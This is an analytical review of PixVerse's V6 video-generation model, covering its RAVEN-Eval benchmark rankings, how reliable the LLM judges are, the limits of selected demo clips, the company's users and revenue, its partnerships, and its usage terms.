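RAVEN-Eval has 150 text-to-video tasks and 100 that start from images. In half of the image tasks, the model continues from a single picture. In the other half, it fills in the video between a first and a last frame, as PixVerse's transition mode does.

Each task has its own rubric, a list of things a good clip must show. In one task, a child throws a yellow ball to another child, who catches it and steps back. The rubric covers whether the ball follows a continuous path, whether the second child catches it and steps back, and whether the sequence is complete. General realism and beauty count only after these points.

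Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) compare the clips in pairs. For each pair, a judge receives the prompt, the rubric and eight frames from each clip, then picks a winner or declares a tie. It repeats the comparison with the clips in the opposite order, because model judges sometimes favor whichever clip comes first. Jia and colleagues call a judgment confident only if both answers agree. They count any other judgment as half a win for each side and give less weight to pairs with fewer confident judgments.

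The scoring model resembles the Bradley-Terry method that Artificial Analysis uses, but it also predicts ties. If two models have strengths $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \frac{\theta_A}{\theta_A + \theta_B + \eta\sqrt{\theta_A\theta_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\eta\sqrt{\theta_A\theta_B}}{\theta_A + \theta_B + \eta\sqrt{\theta_A\theta_B}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how common ties are. With $\eta = 1$, two equally strong models each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A is four times as strong as B, A wins 57 percent of comparisons, B wins 14 percent and 29 percent are ties. A tie therefore counts as evidence that two models are close. Removing this feature lowered agreement with human rankings slightly, from 0.872 to 0.855 for text-to-video.

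Jia and colleagues fit these strengths separately for each task and take their logarithms. They then average each model's results over all tasks and subtract the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary from task to task. They convert the difference to an Elo-like scale on which an average model with no variation scores 1000. A model with the same average that was one unit above it on half the tasks and one unit below on the other half would score 826. The scale therefore favors reliability, which matters to customers who pay for each attempt. Because of this penalty for variation, unlike in an ordinary Elo ranking, gaps between scores don't predict shares of wins.

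### V6's place in RAVEN-Eval

| Tasks | V6's place | V6 | V5.5 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 10th of 20 | 555 ± 17 | 471 ± 15 | 841 ± 21 |
| Continue from one image | 11th of 20 | 687 ± 28 | 329 ± 26 | 1094 ± 16 |
| Fill in between two images | 8th of 14 | 610 ± 35 | 274 ± 28 | 891 ± 10 |
| All tasks | 9th of 20 | 601 | 357 | 904 |

V6 beat V5.5 in all three types of task, and by much wider margins in those that start from images. Early Artificial Analysis votes on silent videos showed a similar pattern, with V6 further ahead of V5.6 in image-to-video than in text-to-video.

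These results are also the best evidence for PixVerse's claim about realistic physics. Two thirds of the image tasks come from ASMR videos, which often show materials being crushed, cut or melted. Typical examples are a hydraulic press flattening an object and a red-hot iron ball sinking through different substances. The general part of every rubric also covers whether objects obey physical laws and whether the amount of material stays the same. V6 scored 645 on text-to-video prompts that need specialist knowledge, such as physics experiments, while V5.5 scored 285. The gap was much smaller on prompts with complex movement, at 531 to 470. V6 therefore seems clearly better than V5.5 at showing how materials behave, and somewhat better at complex movement.

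PixVerse's C1, which the company presents as a model for film production, ranked second at continuing from an image, with 1047 points to V6's 687. The two models scored almost the same in text-to-video.

V6 did worse here than in the silent votes of early April. Newer rivals account for some of the difference, but V6 also trailed models it had matched or beaten in those votes. Kling 3.0 Pro, for example, was level with V6 among voters but 209 points ahead in RAVEN-Eval's text-to-video tasks. Voters choose the clip they prefer, while the rubrics give priority to matching the details of the prompt. V6's clips may be more appealing than accurate, which would also fit its results in AdSpark-Bench, where it came first for attractiveness but followed the shot plan poorly.

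The judges may also have been too strict about details. In the tasks with the most unusual rankings, Jia and colleagues found that the judges sometimes gave too much weight to an object count or a pose and too little to the quality of the whole scene.

### How far to trust the judges

Both groups checked their judges against people using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For RAVEN-Eval, five experts compared clips from 50 of the tasks. The correlation between their ranking of the models and the benchmark's was 0.872 for text-to-video, 0.903 for continuing from an image and 0.821 for filling in between two images. In a ranking of 20 models, 0.872 corresponds to a typical difference of about three places, so human experts could easily have put V6 seventh or 13th in text-to-video, but probably not first or last.

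The judges' results depend heavily on how they are asked. When Jia and colleagues removed the rubrics, the text-to-video correlation fell to 0.754. When they kept the rubrics but had the judges score each clip alone, it fell to 0.672, below VideoScore (0.723) and LOVE (0.711), two models trained specifically to rate video.

The choice of judge matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 alone reached 0.853 for text-to-video, while the small open model Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.423 and gave the same answer in both orders for only 10 percent of pairs. On all 50 tasks together, the panel of three judges did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 alone, reaching 0.874 compared with 0.864.

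Yang and colleagues had six people rate clips for 100 additional products. GPT-5.5's rankings correlated with the raters' at 0.861 for shot type and camera movement, 0.774 for story and 0.719 for attractiveness. GPT-5.5 was thus most reliable on the measure closest to PixVerse's camera claim and least reliable on attractiveness, which V6 won. Both groups' correlations cover a wide range of models, including some weak ones that are easy to rank, so agreement on the order of V6 and its closest rivals is probably lower.

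Eight frames per clip is a serious limitation for judging motion. In a five-second clip, the frames are about 0.7 seconds apart, so a hand could pass through a cup between two frames and go unseen. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their judges have trouble assessing continuous movement.

*HumanScore* (2026) checks for movement errors that frame-based scores can miss. It reconstructs a three-dimensional skeleton from each clip of a moving person, then looks for impossible joint angles, changing bone lengths and sudden jumps in speed. Its scores for speed and smoothness correlated at only 0.19 to 0.35 with common measures of visual quality. It tested V5.5 but not V6. V5.5 came fifth of 13 models, with 87.8 points compared with 96.2 for real videos. Its movements were almost as smooth as real ones (98.3 against 98.6), but it scored only 72.4 for keeping joints within their natural range,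 where real videos scored 99.9. PixVerse claims that V6 improved body language, and running the same 102 prompts on V6 would show whether its joint score has risen.

Programs that predict quality without a rubric are less reliable still. *TREND-10K* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 videos, some generated with PixVerse, and had more than 180 students rate their technical quality, their beauty and how artificial they looked. The published results aren't broken down by generator, so they include no rating for V6. Seven quality predictors trained on an older collection of videos reached correlations of only 0.18 to 0.26 with human ratings of AI-generated actions. Training them on the technical ratings in TREND-10K raised this to between 0.29 and 0.36. V6's last place for the beauty of single frames comes from a predictor of this general kind, so it shouldn't count for much.

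### What could change the order

In RAVEN-Eval's text-to-video tasks, some models' rankings varied widely with the kind of prompt. Veo 3.1 Lite came first on crowded scenes but ninth on complex movement, and LTX 2.3 Fast came third on specialist knowledge but 15th overall. V6 varied much less, coming tenth or 11th on each of these groups of prompts, so its place in the middle of the ranking doesn't depend on one kind of prompt. The margins of error don't account for the choice of prompts, because they come from resampling comparisons on the same tasks.

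Jia and colleagues' choice of tasks probably helped Seedance 2.0. They ran candidate tasks on Seedance 2 Fast and LTX 2.3 Fast, and kept only those where Seedance 2 Fast did at least adequately and LTX 2.3 Fast did badly. The full Seedance 2.0 probably has similar strengths to the Fast version. It also leads V6 in the human votes, so V6 would almost certainly still be behind on tasks chosen neutrally, but perhaps by less.

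In RAVEN-Eval, each model generated three clips per task and GPT-5.4 mini chose what it judged the best one to enter, which hides failed attempts. A model that follows a prompt in 40 percent of its attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts 78 percent of the time. A V6 customer would have to pay for three clips and pick the best one to get the quality that RAVEN-Eval measured. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the weaker judges in the researchers' own tests, so it may not always have picked the best clip.

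The missing comparison with V5.6 would be fairly cheap to add. Jia and colleagues showed that ranking a new model requires comparing it with only five or ten existing ones. In trials that added five models at a time, the resulting text-to-video rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with the full ranking. Generating three silent five-second clips at 720p for each of the 250 tasks would take 33,750 credits with V5.6, or about $150 at PixVerse's best rate, plus the cost of the judges.

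Comparing how well the two models portray characters would require new tasks. AdSpark-Bench tracks the product across cuts but not the people holding it, and neither benchmark separately scores whether a character shows the right emotion.

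## Hands-on tests and use since the launch

PixVerse reviewed V6 itself, using three clips to judge acting, camera work and action. The company generated the clips on its website in March 2026 with text-to-video, aiming for 15 seconds at 1080p with sound. It lists seven criteria, including character identity, camera stability and audio sync, but gives no scores and calls the review qualitative.

### Three clips and what PixVerse reported

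The first prompt describes a male fox demon with ears and a slowly moving tail, who smiles at a girl and gently warns her in Japanese that alleys are dangerous at night. She asks in surprise whether he is a fox spirit. V6 has to keep the ears and tail, give each line to the right character and make two different emotions audible. PixVerse reported that the ears stayed recognizable, the tail moved smoothly and both voices had the right tone. It found the lip movements close enough to the dialogue for a draft. It published no lip-sync score or transcript of what the characters said, and it advises users to check the pronunciation themselves. The scene is also an easy test of PixVerse's claim about emotion, because each character has only one line and one feeling.

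The second clip shows a bee's view as it flies from bright sunlight into a house. The prompt specified a tilted camera, strong motion blur, kitchen objects passing close to the lens and a loud buzz. According to PixVerse, table corners and cabinets kept their shape, the light changed smoothly and the buzz matched the flight. The company says it didn't measure the lens distortion. More importantly, it published only a summary of the prompt, so nobody can rerun the test exactly or check whether the camera followed the path described in the prompt.

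The third clip was meant to follow a giant armored ape through a collapsing city. The prompt specifies a fast, low tracking shot with handheld shake, smoke, falling buildings and sparks from the armor. PixVerse reported that the ape stayed centered in the frame and that debris reacted when it hit the ground. PixVerse didn't count physical errors, which the smoke and camera shake would help hide.

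None of the three prompts, as published, includes a cut between shots, so the review doesn't test PixVerse's multi-shot claim. It compares V6 with V5.6 only on features and prices, not on output from the same prompts.

### What selected clips can show

A good clip proves that V6 can produce such a scene at least once. How often it does so is unknown, because PixVerse hasn't said how many attempts it made or how it chose the clips. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

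$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$ and ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one good clip is 89 percent. The chance of getting one for all three prompts is then 0.89³, or about 71 percent, so the clips in this review could easily have come from a model that fails four times out of five.

Three successes would be weak evidence even if they were PixVerse's only attempts, because a model with a 37 percent success rate would pass all three about 5 percent of the time.

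In a fairer trial, someone outside PixVerse would publish the prompts and pass criteria before generating anything, then make, say, five attempts at each of 30 prompts and keep every clip. Raters would judge the clips blind. A clip of the fox demon might pass if its ears and tail never disappear, the right character speaks each line, and a Japanese speaker who hasn't seen the script can write both lines down correctly.

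The results should include the pass rate for each prompt as well as the overall rate. If 60 of the 150 clips pass, the overall rate is 40 percent whether every prompt passes twice or 12 prompts pass every time and the other 18 never do. A customer who keeps trying will usually get a usable clip in the first case, but retrying is a waste of money in the second.

Attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 150 clips from 30 prompts tell a tester less than 150 clips from 150 prompts. If $k$ is the number of attempts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the equivalent number of independent clips is

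$$\frac{150}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With five attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 150 clips would give about as much information as 68 independent clips. The margin of error on a 40 percent pass rate would be about 12 percentage points instead of 8. Generating all 150 clips at 15 seconds and 1080p with sound would cost about $230 at PixVerse's lowest rate. A comparison with V5.6 would need shorter clips, since PixVerse lists 1080p prices for that model only up to 8 seconds.

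### Few independent accounts

No public, independent review of V6 appears to show both the prompts used and the model's failures. Most pages labeled as reviews come from companies that sell access to the model. The comments on PixVerse's Product Hunt page are closer to independent, but they are short, and PixVerse staff took part in the discussion.

One commenter had used V6 for a few days and praised its motion, lighting and textures. Another, who had only seen someone else's clip, thought it looked alive. A third liked the control over first and last frames and said the model's ranking made sense if the consistency was "actually there", which suggests they hadn't tested it. The commenters broadly agreed with PixVerse about how the motion looks, but none described a specific camera move, a face that changed, a spoken line or a cut.

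The most useful comment came from a user who said that new models tend to have amazing demos but disappoint people who try their own prompts, and asked how V6 was different. A team member called the concern fair and pointed to PixVerse's 100 million users, its tutorials, and templates that people can remix, but gave no success rate. Templates also avoid the problem the user raised, because someone who remixes one doesn't have to write a prompt from scratch.

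PixVerse described the speech in the fox demon clip favorably, but in AdSpark-Bench, V6 had the least accurate narration of the seven models with sound. Both could be true, since two short lines in one chosen clip are much easier to get right than the narration for 220 advertisements.

### Users and revenue

PixVerse's user and revenue figures cover the whole company, not just V6. Its customers can also use older models, ready-made templates and the Chinese app, and the company hasn't published a count of V6 users or clips.

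The July figures below come from 钟 (2026), *爱诗科技完成29.8亿元C轮融资，阿里领投，PixVerse全球用户突破1.5亿*. The November figure comes from company text in Sina Tech's *爱诗科技PixVerse 与 OpenAI 共同推出产品集成和创作者教育计划，高效打通 AI 创意全流程* (2026).

| 2026 | Registered users | Monthly active users |
|---|---|---|
| March | More than 100 million | 16 million |
| July | More than 150 million | More than 15 million |
| November | More than 170 million | Not given |

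钟 says PixVerse gained 50 million new users in the four months to July. But it had passed 100 million users in September 2025, so some of those people probably joined before March. Monthly use did not clearly increase after V6's launch. It may have risen slightly, since the July figure is rounded, but only about one in ten registered users was active that month.

Many users probably have little need for multi-shot filmmaking. Co-founder Xie said in Huxiu's *AI短视频正在吃掉更多Token* (2026) that more than half of the platform's users were making their first video. He also said PixVerse was trying a mix of advertising and subscriptions in some emerging markets.

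The most recent revenue figure predates V6 by at least three months, so it can't show whether V6 sold well. Caixin's *爱诗科技C轮融资29.8亿元 AI视频模型加注实时交互* (2026) reports, from the company's own disclosure, that annualized revenue passed $40 million in October 2025. Huxiu dates the $40 million to the end of that year.

About 80 percent of that revenue came from consumer subscriptions and about a fifth from the programming interface, according to 朝阳资本论. More than half of the total came from European and American users. The column puts PixVerse's revenue at about a tenth of Kling's, which was running at nearly $500 million a year in March 2026. The gap in March may have been smaller, because the two figures are five months apart and PixVerse's revenue had grown more than tenfold in less than a year before October.

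On 14 July the company announced that its Series C round had reached 2.98 billion yuan, a little over $400 million. Caixin gives this as the round's total, so it includes the money announced in March. If the reported $300 million for March is right, the July investors added a little over $100 million. Alibaba led this second part, which valued the company at more than $2 billion.

### Business customers and OpenAI

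钟 names Alibaba, Mango Media, the marketing company BlueFocus and the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment as business partners. All but Mango Media are also investors, so their partnerships are weaker evidence of demand than contracts with unconnected customers. The article doesn't specify which models the partners use or how much they use them.

Xie told Huxiu in July that sales to businesses were still at an early stage but growing well. Mobile app developers accounted for nearly half of the use of PixVerse's API. This use can be hard to see from outside because an app's customers may not know which company generates their videos.

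The editing service Picsart offers V6 and C1 in its AI Playground and AI Video Generator, according to its *Start generating cinematic videos with PixVerse*. Picsart evidently thought V6 was worth offering, but it gives no figures for how much its customers use it.

In November, less than six weeks after OpenAI shut down Sora's API, PixVerse and OpenAI announced product integrations and a joint training program for creators. PixVerse now has an official plugin for ChatGPT and Codex that lets users generate videos by describing them in a conversation. The plugin also works with Canvas, PixVerse's workspace for comparing and refining clips.

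At the first online seminar, OpenAI engineer Tyler Ryu showed how he animated a game character. He used the plugin to turn a picture of the character into a video of it walking, then had Codex transfer the movement to the character in the game. He estimated that general AI gets 80 to 90 percent of the way and that the last step needs a specialized video model. Sina Tech's text doesn't name the PixVerse model he used, so the demonstration may not have tested V6.

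The creators at the seminar gave advice relevant to V6's problems with consistency. One recommended using reference images of a character from the front, back and side, plus a close-up of the face. Another makes the reference images first, then a storyboard, and generates video last, because fixing a mistake in a storyboard costs much less than remaking a clip.

### C1, R2 and V6's place in the range

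PixVerse (2026) announced C1, its first model built for film production, on 7 April, eight days after V6. Like V6, C1 makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 1080p with sound. It costs one credit more per second than V6 at every resolution. Its main addition is storyboard input. The user combines three to nine drawn panels into one image, and C1 turns each panel into a shot. The maker of the flask advertisement could use C1 to sketch the tent, the hands and the woman drinking instead of describing them.

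In its review of C1, PixVerse recommends C1 for fights, fantasy effects and transformations, and V6 for product clips, people talking to the camera and social media posts. This is a narrower role for V6 than at launch, when PixVerse promoted it for action sequences. The armored ape is the kind of scene PixVerse now recommends C1 for.

The same review describes V6's multi-shot feature as "manual per-shot generation" and says C1 divides a prompt into shots automatically. Its description of V6 contradicts both the model's announcement and the multi-shot switch in the developer documentation. Picsart also lists multi-shot generation as a new feature in V6. The documentation is the best evidence because developers' programs have to work with it, and AdSpark-Bench also recorded cuts in many V6 clips. The review's description is probably a mistake or an oversimplification.

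PixVerse was more specific about failures in this review. After testing C1 for a week, it reported that feet still slid during fast action, that the model could omit some moves from long fight descriptions, and that it could misjudge where one shot ended when storyboard panels were similar. PixVerse gave C1 8.5 out of 10 for action and 7.5 for character consistency. It didn't score V6 on the same scenes, so the review doesn't show how much a user gains by switching.

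R2, which PixVerse released on 23 September, is for interactive worlds and doesn't replace V6. Users can move a character with the keyboard and type instructions while the video runs. ifanr, which carried the company's announcement, describes a demonstration in which a user tells a character to grow wings and fly, then to burst into flames. When the character lands, the fire spreads to the grass. According to 朝阳资本论, PixVerse had turned its real-time technology into a game engine, PixVerse Game, in July.

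PixVerse called V6 its "flagship" in the C1 announcement, and Caixin still listed it among the company's latest models in July. By November the company was describing three families, V for general video, C for film and R for real-time worlds, without naming a flagship. The V6 generation still seems to lead the general family, but the example on PixVerse's current developer page uses the newer v6-max. It is unclear whether the original V6 is still the flagship.

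### Likenesses, characters and labels

PixVerse's terms for developers forbid users to violate other people's portrait rights, including by forgery, or to infringe intellectual property. This matters to a flask maker who wants a famous actor or a cartoon character in the advertisement. The terms have no separate rule for copyrighted characters and don't describe any check that the person in a reference photo has agreed to appear.

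PixVerse's terms place most of the legal risk on the customer. The company warns that generated content carries some risk of infringement, and customers must compensate it if their clips cause it losses. PixVerse limits its own liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Advertisers also face conflicting clauses. One allows unrestricted commercial use of generated content, but another bans commercial use of the API without PixVerse's written authorization and gives advertising videos made "without legal authorization" as an example. Written permission from PixVerse would be the safest option.

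Website users have different rules. PixVerse's *Community Guidelines* ban copyright infringement, deceptive content and sharing other people's private information. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and users can appeal by email. Atlas Cloud's article *One Person, One Account?* (2026) quotes consumer terms dated 7 May 2026 that limit clips to non-commercial purposes unless the user gets permission or a license from the relevant rights holders. Atlas Cloud resells access to PixVerse's models through its own programming interface, so it benefits if the website's terms look restrictive.

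In another article, Atlas Cloud reports that PixVerse bans sexual content showing real people without their consent and screens both the prompt and the finished clip. PixVerse last updated its guidelines in March 2025, before its models had native audio. Neither the guidelines nor the developer terms mention imitating a real person's voice.

Developers may not remove or change the "AI-generated" label in the data that PixVerse's servers return, or mislead others into thinking a person made the clip. They must also keep any mark that PixVerse requires in the video to show its source. But viewers don't see the label in the returned data, and they can't rely on seeing one in the video, because Atlas Cloud says free clips carry a watermark but advertises its own PixVerse output as watermark-free. It is unclear whether V6 also embeds an invisible mark.

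None of these rules or news reports mentions an incident involving V6, such as a lawsuit over a character or a harmful fake of a real person. That is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because funding news and company documents would rarely mention one.
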